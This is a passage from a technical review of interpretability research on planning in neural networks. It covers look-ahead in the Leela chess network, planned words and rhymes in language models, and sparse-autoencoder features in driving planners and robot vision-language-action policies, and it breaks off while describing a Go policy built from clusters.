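Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on chess puzzles in 2024. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first player's second turn is the third move. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

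The puzzles came from a set of 900,000 on Lichess. Filtering removed every puzzle that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those, and every puzzle that Leela itself got wrong, since there was no reason to expect the right line in its activations. This left about 22,500 puzzles. The results therefore describe difficult tactical positions, many of which involve a sacrifice. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square that the first move went to, compared with 47% before filtering.

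The main test was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly different board, for example by removing one piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's answer but had little effect on the weaker network's. They ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. If this made the right move less likely, the activations at that square held information the network needed.

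They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

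A single attention head carries part of the later move's influence on the earlier one. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions, which in Leela are squares. One head in layer 12 often links the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting this link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network must also carry this influence in other ways.

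The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's target square *y*, given the first move's target square *t*₁:

score(*y*) = *h*(*y*)ᵀ *U*ᵀ*V* *h*(*t*₁) + *c*

Here *h* is the activation vector at a square, and the probe learns *U*, *V* and *c*. It compares two squares, so it is somewhat more powerful than a linear probe. The probe chose the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. Such a high score is possible only because Leela had solved every puzzle in the set and each puzzle had a single best line.

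### Longer lines, and two lines at once

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice above is a "112" puzzle, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In "123" puzzles, all three squares differ. The head in layer 12 had its strongest effect in 112 puzzles, while no single head mattered much in 123 puzzles. The head also seemed to respond to the same pattern later in a line, for example when the third and fourth moves shared a square and the fifth landed elsewhere. The network may reuse one mechanism at several depths, but only for certain kinds of tactic.

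Cruz found information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, which is the first player's fourth. Probe accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was low, though still higher than for a random network. The trained network may not be able to use a line that long reliably.

Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line per puzzle. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, in which Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the *other* line more likely, which is expected if the network weighs the two lines against each other. Cruz concedes that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network still counts as a learned planner on these puzzles, because the future moves it represents affect its choice.

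### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Leela's network sometimes represents the winning line but plays another move. Sandmann and colleagues found these cases by reading a move from every layer. For each layer, they switched off everything the later layers would add and passed the result to the final stage. In what they call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer ranks the right move first, but the final output ranks another first.

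The dataset contains 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them and ends in checkmate in 45.6%, yet the network usually plays a quiet move. Look-ahead seems to work normally in these positions. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the change came in the feed-forward step that follows.

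The researchers suspected that the network had learned a preference for safety. For each of several concepts in Stockfish's evaluation function, they calculated the direction in activation space that most changes how strongly the network's moves favour that concept. When they steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit let the network solve 519 more but made it lose 129, while steering along random directions did much worse.

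This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors. But the edited network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit does more than recover answers the network had already found. Part of the gain may come from more aggressive play, which suits puzzles.

The training objective does not explain the errors either. When the researchers ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits on forgotten puzzles. The caution was probably useful in ordinary training games and carried over to positions where it does harm.

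Whether a component counts as a decision concept depends on the positions used to test it and on whether "choice" means the top move or the probabilities of all moves, so a researcher has to state both. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the link from the third move's square to the first move's square lowers the probability of the right move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead signal affects the output, but the network chooses a wrong move with or without it. In a solved puzzle, the same signal can determine which move the network chooses.

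The override also matters for transfer. A student trained to copy Leela's final probabilities would learn the excessive caution along with the tactics, while one that received only the look-ahead component might find checkmates that Leela misses. Jiao and colleagues provide some support for this idea with Maia-2, the network that imitates players of different strengths. They retrained its final layer using only activations from the highest rating setting, and the new layer kept most of its improvement at lower settings, apparently because the activations there contain the information needed for better moves in much the same form.

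### Contrastive sparse autoencoders

The Leela studies discussed so far located look-ahead by square, layer and attention head. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, looked for sparse features that describe plans in an older, convolutional version of Leela. The method used pairs of good and worse lines of play, like those used to find AlphaZero's concept vectors.

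Each input joins the activations for a starting position to those for a later position in one of the two lines. The autoencoder divides its features into two groups. Shared features, *c*, should describe the starting position, and differentiating features, *d*, should describe what separates the lines. With + for the good line and − for the worse one, the contrastive part of the loss is

‖*c*⁺ − *c*⁻‖₁ + ‖*d*⁺ ⊙ *d*⁻‖₁

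where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term is zero if the shared features have the same strengths in both lines. The second is zero if no differentiating feature is active in both. For example, *d*⁺ = (3, 0) and *d*⁻ = (0, 2) cost nothing, whereas (3, 0) and (1, 2) cost 3. Besides the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity, Poupart added one that makes the shared features rebuild the starting position and another that trains a linear classifier to tell good lines from bad ones by their differentiating features.

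The dictionary had 2,048 features, with 73 active on average, and explained 81% of the variance in activation vectors of 256 numbers each. At 8 bits per number, the bound on description length given earlier is about 1,400 bits, compared with 2,048 bits for the original activations, so the code is only moderately compact.

As a sanity check, Poupart trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of line apart on new examples. The last column gives the accuracy that these scores imply if good and bad lines are equally common:

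| Features | F1 | Precision | Recall | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.537 | 0.541 | 0.534 | 54% |
| Differentiating | 0.566 | 0.575 | 0.557 | 57% |
| Both | 0.578 | 0.584 | 0.571 | 58% |

The paper's table shows that the probe did slightly better with the differentiating features than with the shared ones on all three measures, as intended, although Poupart's text says the opposite. Because there were equal numbers of good and bad lines, calling every line good would give a higher F1 than the probe's, 0.67, but an accuracy of only 50%. The probe's 57% accuracy is more disappointing because training had directly rewarded the differentiating features for separating the lines.

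Even a high score would be weak evidence of planning concepts. A worse line often loses a piece, so a feature that tracks material could help identify it. More importantly, the later half of each input comes from running the network on the later position, so a feature may describe how the network represents that position once it is on the board and be absent when the network chooses the first move. Jenner and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the future move from the network's activations on the starting position alone.

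Some shared features also responded to one particular line, behavior Poupart compares to a look-up table, and 153 of them hardly ever fired. Poupart hand-picked the two features presented as meaningful, one for protecting pieces and one for rook threats, and didn't edit either to see whether the network's move changed.

### Sparse features that affect Leela's moves

In a later study, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) added the missing interventions. They decomposed BT4, a newer Leela network that solves 97% of mate-in-two puzzles without search. They trained transcoders on its feed-forward steps and a similar sparse replacement, called Lorsa, on its attention. Each replacement has 16,384 features per layer, of which 30 are active at each square. Each explains more than 60% of the variance, so it may miss over a third in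 the worst layers.

To explain a move, the researchers remove active features one at a time and record how much the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects and test which of them influence one another. In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 slightly prefers a pawn capture. Several edits changed the probability of the queen move:

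| Edit | Probability of checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the bishop's support for h7 in three attention features | 23.4% |
| Subtract those three features at double strength | 0.7% |
| Copy "enemy rook defends this square" onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% |

Taking the g2 pawn off the board gave a result of 91.7%, nearly the same as removing its feature. The researchers conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence in this position, which fits the pattern in the forgotten puzzles. The double-strength result is less reliable than the others because that intervention pushes the features past zero to values they may never normally take. These features change the network's choice, but they describe the present board. The same is probably true of many of the fork and pin features that *Chessformer* (2026) reports in Maia-3, another chess transformer.

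Another of Lin and colleagues' cases does involve a later move. It has the same combination as the 2024 example, with a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook checkmate on h4. Features for a rook attack were active at h4, and an attention feature in the last layer carried information from them to g6, where the knight lands. Sparse features can therefore follow the route that Jenner and colleagues found by patching. But this is a single position, and a "rook attack on h4" feature might represent a threat that already exists on the board. Comparing its activity on similar boards where Black's capture doesn't allow the checkmate would help settle this.

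The researchers also compared the 100 most influential features for each of Leela's two most probable moves. On average, 7% of the features in either set appeared in both, and only 1.6% did when the network was confident. This fits Cruz's evidence that the network processes alternative lines at the same time and largely separately.

### Planned words in language models

In a language model, the equivalent of a future move is a word that the model has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen argue that being able to decode such a word is not enough to show planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future but needs no plan. They require a representation of the later word that meets two conditions:

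1. Forward planning: it causes the model to write that word later.
2. Backward planning: it also causes the model to write words beforehand that fit it.

In their simplest task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. In a second task, the model must choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number of dogs left. In a third, which gave weaker results, it must choose the Spanish article "el" or "la" before a noun.

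The researchers used transcoders to trace these choices in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the word "is", a typical circuit in the largest model contains features for "accountant", which activate other features that favour "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better on cases that required "an", and the largest model got more than 80% of them right.

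Removing the planning features made "an" less likely in cases where a model had correctly chosen it. In cases where a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying the features by five made it much more likely, even in the two middle-sized models, while boosting random features did not help. Neither edit had much effect when the right answer was "a", perhaps because the models produce "a" by default and need a plan only to produce "an".

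The "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" mostly through intermediate features. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features but held all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. This counts against the simpler explanation that the feature raises the score directly because the two words often occur together. The planning features therefore meet the definition of a decision concept, although the plan extends only to the word after next.

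### Does a rhyme shape the line before it?

A rhyming couplet allows a longer plan. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes such couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", "rabbit" features were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing these features made the model more likely to end the second line with another rhyme, such as "habit", and changed the words leading up to it. The evidence was a few examples from one closed model.

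Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different one. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes without steering, so the features control the ending. To test backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines and had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered lines didn't seem to lead up to that rhyme any better than the originals. In most of the circuits, the model retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end of the second. A few circuits did contain features that set up a short phrase, such as "in the night".

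Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. For the backward test, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word, then had the model complete the remaining text without steering. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance.

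The two backward tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model during the test, which may have produced the new rhyme regardless of the line's wording and so hidden any preparation. Maar and colleagues tested the line alone, which seems fairer. But their steering vector contains every average difference between the two sets of first lines. If lines ending in "-ight" are more often about darkness, the vector may change the topic of the second line, and the model could then write "night" without planning for the sound.

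Steering at the line break is a better test of planning than steering at the last word of the first line. The activations at the last word already represent how that word sounds, so changing them is much like changing the word, and the rhyme would follow even if the model planned nothing. For steering to work at the line break, the model has to have moved information about the rhyme there. All the models responded to steering at the last word, but Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

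Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probing and patching at the line break in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could decode the coming rhyme there, more accurately in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of the endings to the other rhyme (95% interval 48–78%, from only five pairs of prompts). In every other model they tested, the same replacement had almost no effect, although replacing the activations at the last word did change the rhyme.

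In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, which together redirected 57% of the endings. Size alone doesn't explain why this model differs, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large and its rhyme still depends on the last word.

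## Sparse features in driving and robot policies

Language models and models that play chess or Sokoban choose each step from a fixed list of words or moves. Cars and robot arms move continuously, so researchers have to measure how far an edit to the activations shifts the path. The input is a camera image, and it is hard to change one thing in it without changing others. There are also no game rules from which a program could work out the true concepts. A simulator can report whether a gripper is holding a bowl, but nobody knows everything a driving network should represent in a street scene. Researchers often test for speed and route instead, even when the network receives these as inputs.

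### A planner with a single vector

The driving planner of Gagvani and colleagues first computes its single vector of 384 numbers as a linear function of the route instruction (straight, left or right) and four seconds of the car's past motion. Four transformer blocks then add information from the front camera. The planner scores 50 candidate trajectories, each a sequence of accelerations and turning rates over five seconds. A trajectory's score predicts its average distance from the path the human driver took. On Waymo's recordings of rare and difficult scenes, the chosen path was on average 1.40 metres from the driver's.

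The researchers trained a TopK SAE after each block, with 384 features, 24 of which are active at a time. At 8 bits per number, the bound on description length given earlier is about 400 bits, compared with 3,072 for the vector itself. But they report only this one level of sparsity and no explained variance, so it is unclear how much the code leaves out.

To group the last block's features, they dropped those that fired in fewer than 0.5% or more than half of scenes, leaving 258. They then linked features that tended to fire together, and 161 of the 258 fell into four clusters. The scenes that most activated each cluster were slow driving straight ahead (64 features), slow left turns (36), fast driving straight ahead (34) and slow right turns (27). A stricter linking threshold kept these four clusters and added two tiny ones, while a looser one merged nearly everything.

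When the researchers assigned each scene to its most active cluster, the cluster matched the route instruction 98.3% of the time (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right). These figures imply that 78–89% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would be right that often. More importantly, the route instruction and the car's speed, which the SAE found without labels, are both inputs to the vector. An SAE on an untrained copy of the planner would probably find the route too.

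To get a better idea of what the network adds, the researchers ran a variance analysis on 9,000 images, pairing each with every combination of three route instructions and two past motions (stopped, or moving steadily at about 6 metres per second). The instruction, the past motion and their interaction accounted for 67.0% of the variance in the SAE features. The image alone accounted for 14.3%, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. An interaction means that one input changes the effect of another, as when "turn left" has a different effect at a junction than on an open road.

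About a third of the variance depends on the image in some way, so the features do more than copy the instruction and the speed. The exact shares depend on the test, which paired every instruction with every scene, even when the instruction made no sense there. A concept such as "stop for this light" would have to be in the third that depends on the image, and the four clusters give little information about that part.

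### Image edits and steering

To find features that respond to the camera, Gagvani and colleagues used an image-editing model to change 615 scenes, for example by turning a green light red. They then reran the planner with the same instruction and past motion. In one scene, the red light strongly changed a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping fully. The editing model sometimes made unintended changes. In one case, it added a stop sign but also deleted some parked cars, so either edit could have caused any change in the features.

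The researchers also strengthened single features and generated new trajectories. In the 64 scenes where feature 137 was most active, strengthening it consistently increased braking, by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. This feature belongs to the cluster for fast driving straight ahead, so a feature's effect can differ from what its cluster's label suggests.

A feature for "stop for a red light" should become stronger when the light turns red, and strengthening it should make the car brake. The two effects had the same sign in 61% of cases, but their correlation was only 0.17, so one explained about 3% of the variation in the other. Some features respond to red lights and some control braking, but there is only weak evidence that they are the same features. All these tests used recorded scenes, so they don't show what would happen if the edited planner kept driving.

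### The adapter test

The planner often generates a better trajectory than the one it chooses. On average, its choice ranked 16.7th out of 50 candidates by closeness to the driver's path. Gagvani and colleagues tried to improve the choice with an adapter, a small network attached to the trained planner. For each candidate, the adapter receives the SAE features, the trajectory and its original score, and predicts the error in that score. The researchers add this correction to the score and choose again from the same 50 candidates, leaving the planner and the SAE unchanged.

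They compared the SAE features with two alternatives. In one, the adapter received the original 384 numbers. In the other, the SAE's encoder was replaced with one of the same size and design, which was trained from random weights together with the adapter.

| What the adapter receives | Average rank of the choice | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 16.7 | – |
| Original vector | 16.2 | 2.74% |
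| Output of an encoder trained with the adapter | 16.1 | 2.86% |
| SAE features | 15.6 | 3.44% |

The average error is 1.40 metres. The SAE version brings the path about 4.8 cm closer to the driver's, and the version with the original vector brings it about 3.8 cm closer. The adapter achieves about 80% of the improvement without an SAE, and the SAE features add about 1 cm. The researchers give no error bars, and they used the same validation scenes to decide when to stop training and to measure the result. A difference this small could disappear if the experiment were repeated.

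An SAE can't add information, so if the advantage is real, it must come from how the features represent the information. Sparsity could explain this, but so could the SAE's training on 415,663 training scenes before the adapter's training began. Training an ordinary autoencoder on the same scenes, without the sparsity, would help separate the two explanations.

This is a form of transfer, since a new network uses the features. But the adapter mixes all 384 of them in non-linear layers, so the test doesn't show which concept helped. The full planner also still has to run.

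### What features revealed about driving failures

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, do compare several levels of sparsity. They inserted SAEs into GTRS, a planner that scores each candidate trajectory separately for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other criteria. They then measured a combined driving score, which was 0.524 without an SAE. These are the results for TopK SAEs:

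| Features | Active | Explained variance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The best reconstruction did not give the best driving, which got worse when reconstruction rose from 96.5% to 98.1%. The last SAE scored higher than the intact planner. Since it was only supposed to copy the activations, small copying errors can apparently raise the score by about 0.03 without anyone correcting a concept.

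Motzkus and Bernhard chose the SAE with 256 features, partly because single features in it tracked the car's speed, acceleration and driving command best. To see what each feature affects, they replaced its value with its average and measured the change in each of the planner's scores. Features that fire when there is a car ahead influenced the collision scores, as expected, but also the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because a car close ahead often means a junction. The planner may rely partly on the other car instead of the light, which could cause errors at an empty junction. They did not show that this had caused a wrong decision, and the planner scored 0.999 for traffic lights.

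In another planner, iPad, removing the rear camera's image changed none of the features. The planner's predictions did not measurably depend on that camera either, so the planner had apparently learned not to use it. This finding is useful, but a researcher could make it without an SAE by removing the image and checking the output.

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to correct GTRS by setting three features to zero. One had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875. Progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the car drove more cautiously. The improvement is much larger than the accidental one in the table, but Motzkus and Bernhard didn't test three random features for comparison. They also don't say what the features they chose represent,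 so the result doesn't identify a decision concept.

### Named features in robot policies

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a text instruction and output robot arm movements. OpenVLA generates each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model generates text. π₀.₅ and LingBot-VLA instead combine a vision-language backbone with a separate "action expert", which refines random noise into a short sequence of movements.

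Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) report the most careful test of feature names in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They trained SAEs on all three policies, with four times as many features as the layer has numbers. For one set of OpenVLA tasks, about 50 of 16,384 features were active at a time and explained 78% of the variance from new starting positions. At 8 bits per number, this code takes about 1,100 bits instead of 32,768.

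Before looking at any feature, the researchers fixed a list of concepts that the simulator or the robot's sensors could label. Some describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the coming action, such as "gripper closes next". A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature fires, and the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true. The name must then pass the same test on attempts not used to choose it. The firings must come from at least five of these attempts, with no more than half from any one.

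The researchers applied the same rule to raw coordinates, which are the individual numbers in a layer, and to random directions. The table counts the concepts whose names held on new attempts:

| Policy and task | SAE features | Raw coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, each of four simulated tasks | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
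| π₀.₅ on a real robot, backbone, pot and lid | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| π₀.₅ on a real robot, backbone, stacking cups | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| π₀.₅ on a real robot, action expert's first step, either task | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In OpenVLA, names given to SAE features still held from new starting positions and on a task that no part of the method had seen. None held for raw coordinates, random directions, neurons or features from an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the policy. No names held in any of the policies when the labels were shuffled, so chance doesn't explain the results.

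The SAE's advantage was clearest for the state of the robot and the objects. For upcoming movements, raw coordinates did nearly as well in LingBot-VLA, whose action expert works close to the output. The table may also understate how well raw coordinates did there, because the researchers counted coordinates that rise with a concept separately from those that fall with it, and the two groups together could cover more concepts than either alone. In the last row, where the action expert has only just begun to refine the noise, raw coordinates did better than the SAE.

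The naming rule requires high precision but accepts low recall. A feature with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.05 has an F1 of only 0.09, far below the scores for board features in chess. The rule probably also favours sparse features, because it counts a unit as firing above a cut-off of at most 30% of its highest value. A raw coordinate is almost never zero, so it might need a higher cut-off to be precise. The raw activations did contain the information, since linear probes could read the concepts almost perfectly on the real robot. The SAE's contribution was to isolate some of these concepts in single features without labels.

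These names were fairly reproducible. Two SAEs trained on OpenVLA from different random seeds shared 81–83% of their named features, while the language-model SAEs described earlier shared 30% of all features. The comparison favors the robot SAEs, because features that pass a naming test are probably more stable than average.

### Control in the right and the wrong direction

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether OpenVLA uses the features. Throughout each attempt at an unseen task, they held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value. For 12 of 14 movements, this raised the share of steps in the intended direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features and random directions raised it by no more than 8 percentage points. A direction fitted to the labels worked about as well as the single SAE feature. The edits were far stronger than anything the policy would normally produce,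 but they show that the features can control the arm, so the features count as decision concepts. However, the features concern the next movement and are closer to the Sokoban network's next-move channels than to its box arrows.

In π₀.₅, the same edit had the opposite effect to the one the feature's name suggested. Strengthening a feature named "+x", which reliably fired before movements in the +x direction, reduced the share of such movements from 36% to 6%. The name was accurate on new attempts, and linear probes trained on the same decision also pointed the wrong way. Strengthening a feature that seemed to mean "−x", but was not reliable enough to be given that name, produced movement along +x on every step, and the robot failed every attempt.

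Perhaps the "+x" feature partly tracks the half-finished movement that the action expert receives as input, and the expert reduces a value that already looks large. Whatever the cause, a feature can predict an action almost perfectly and still have the opposite effect on it. A student given this feature as a label would learn the right association, but using it to steer the robot would produce the wrong movement.

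The researchers also used the named features to detect failures. A simple linear or tree model tracked recently active features and raised an alarm when their pattern looked unlike that of successful attempts. On simulated tasks with π₀.₅, it scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one 99.1% of the time, compared with 98.8% for a monitor using all the activations. It also raised half as many false alarms. On the real robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator ended failing attempts within about two seconds.

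Explaining a failure was harder than detecting it. A language model turned the record of named features into a short note, for example that the policy had decided to close the gripper but never represented the bowl as grasped. The note identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their list of concepts, which omits the stages that distinguish types of failure.

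### High explained variance, no completed tasks

The clearest case of explained variance failing as a measure comes from Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the robot attempt its tasks in simulation:

| Policy and layer | Explained variance | Success, original | Success, reconstruction |
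|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π₀.₅ backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π₀.₅ action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 separate values, so a small error can make it choose a different one. These errors build up, and the robot usually stalls. π₀.₅ produces continuous movements, which seem to tolerate small errors better. The explained variance may also be misleading. Ahmed and colleagues excluded two tokens per image from OpenVLA's data because those tokens' vectors were far longer than the rest. If Jin and colleagues' data included such vectors, an SAE could explain almost all the variance by reconstructing them and still lose information the robot needs to act.

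### General features or remembered episodes

A feature that fires only in one recorded attempt is of little use to another agent. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed at most one robot feature in ten as general and the rest as memorised. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to averaging all the tokens in an image into one vector before training the SAE. Their own results show that general features exist, but they didn't test averaged tokens under their naming rule. The proportions in the two studies may also be similar. In π₀.₅, Ahmed and colleagues' failure monitor used 4,425 named features out of 36,864 across six SAEs, or about 12%. The other 88% aren't necessarily memorised, since the list of concepts was limited.

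A feature that represents a particular task is easy to mistake for one that represents failure. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 OpenVLA attempts at ten tasks and trained an SAE on activations averaged over the image. The features predicted failure about as well as the original activations did. For each feature, the researchers checked how many of the 30 attempts in which it was most active succeeded. For six of the ten features they list as most strongly linked to success or failure, all 30 attempts came from a single task.

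Three of these six features seem to mark failure, with only one success in 30 attempts, but they may simply recognise moka pots. All their attempts come from a task in which the robot must put two moka pots on a stove, and OpenVLA fails that task 88% of the time. Thirty of its 50 attempts chosen at random would include between three and four successes on average, and one or none about 3% of the time. In a search through 2,048 features, some will reach that level by luck.

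Feature 480 is a better candidate, because the attempts in which it fires most strongly include 29 failures across four tasks. In the moka pot task, it often fires when the gripper has stalled near a pot. In another task, it fires when the robot holds a mug near an open microwave, which Rogers and colleagues describe as ordinary progress. The feature therefore fires in more than one task, but its meaning changes between them. The researchers didn't edit any features, so they can't say whether feature 480 contributes to the failures.

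To test whether features generalize across tasks, Jin and colleagues identified recurring events from the path of the robot's hand, such as approaching or releasing an object, and looked for features whose activity changed at those moments. They then suppressed each feature in the task where they had found it and in a different task. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the different one. For π₀.₅'s action expert, the rate fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. The features therefore matter across tasks, perhaps because they contribute to movements that many tasks share.

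Some of this damage may have little to do with what the features represent. In a separate test on the action expert, suppressing a selected SAE feature reduced success from 99% to 77%. A change of the same size reduced it to 79.5% along a principal component and to 89% along a random direction. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues strengthened a randomly chosen feature, and the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher while completing all 30 attempts. Their ranking by events had not selected this feature, so the ranking can miss features that change how the robot moves.

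Even a general feature may describe only what is happening now. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) therefore distinguish between memorised, reactive and predictive features. Reactive features describe the current scene or stage of a task, while predictive features carry information about later states or actions. They compared seven policies and found the clearest predictive structure in the kind of policy that generates an image of the future before choosing an action. One of their measures is whether a feature's direction resembles the network's activations a few steps later. Much of a tabletop scene stays the same from one step to the next, so a feature for the present scene could also score well. A feature that represents a plan should predict the later activations better than the current activations do.

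## Building simpler policies from recovered components

The robot features in the previous section were used only within the policies they came from. A more ambitious use would be to run a simpler controller on them, such as a short list of rules that takes "bowl grasped" and "gripper open" as inputs and chooses the next movement. If this controller worked about as well as the original network, that would suggest the features contain most of the information needed for the decision, in a form a person can check. But the result could be credited to the features only if the same controller did worse with less carefully chosen inputs.

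### A fair comparison

Suppose one layer of a planner outputs 256 numbers, and a researcher has recovered 20 components from it. The simple policy is a decision tree with at most 50 leaves, trained to copy the planner's actions. The researcher trains it once on the 20 components and then again on each of these inputs, with the same positions and the same size limit:

| Alternative input | What equal performance would suggest |
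|---|---|
| All 256 activations | The components did not make the decision easier to compute |
| The first 20 principal components | Any compact summary of the layer would do |
| 20 random directions | The choice of directions hardly matters |
| 20 components from an untrained copy | The planner's training hardly matters |
| The board itself | The teacher's actions were enough |

The last comparison matters most to someone who wants to replace the planner, because only the tree that takes the board as input can run without the planner.

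Two common scores for the tree are its return when it plays by itself and its fidelity, which is the share of positions in which it picks the planner's action.

Untrained networks can be good sources of features. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Atari agents whose image-processing layers kept their random initial weights. The next layer, which did learn, had 64 neurons. In three runs of Pong with the same settings, only 5, 7 and 11 of them were active, and the agents scored +14, +18.4 and +18.7 out of a possible 21. So expert play with few active neurons doesn't show that their input features were learned.

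### Sparse features as the input

Hardly anyone has run this comparison with sparse features from a planner. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* includes a suitable linear readout, which predicts the agent's action scores from the sparse code, but uses it to help train the SAE. To test it as a policy, a researcher could let the readout choose the moves and compare its mistakes per episode with those of a readout from all 256 activations.

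Gagvani and colleagues compared SAE features with the original vector in their driving adapter, but the adapter corrected the planner's scores instead of replacing the planner. The Sokoban readout replaced the network's last stage, but it used probes trained on labels.

Zhang combined sparse features with decision trees in Othello, but the trees predict features from facts about the board and don't choose moves. In a more relevant experiment, Zhang removed the least active transcoder features from each layer to find the smallest set that kept the network's accuracy at about 99.5%. The second layer needed 205 of its 820 live features, and the last layer needed 800 of 3,151. A tree could describe 150 of the 291 necessary features in the first layer almost perfectly, but only 2 of the 800 in the last layer. A reduced set of features can therefore preserve accuracy without being readable, at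 least in a network that only learned which moves are legal.

### A Go policy with 64 possible inputs

Pravetz built a simple policy from the k-means clusters described earlier, which sort 128-number encodings of Go positions into 64 groups, and then moved the policy between agents. The three agents learned 7×7 Go separately. Two used the standard reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and DQN, and the third imitated GnuGo, an open-source Go program.

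The new policy receives only the number of the current cluster. It looks up a learned vector for that cluster, passes it through a small network and outputs a probability for each of 50 actions (49 points and a pass). Since there are only 64 possible inputs, a 64-row table could replace the policy, with each row ranking the actions in a fixed order.

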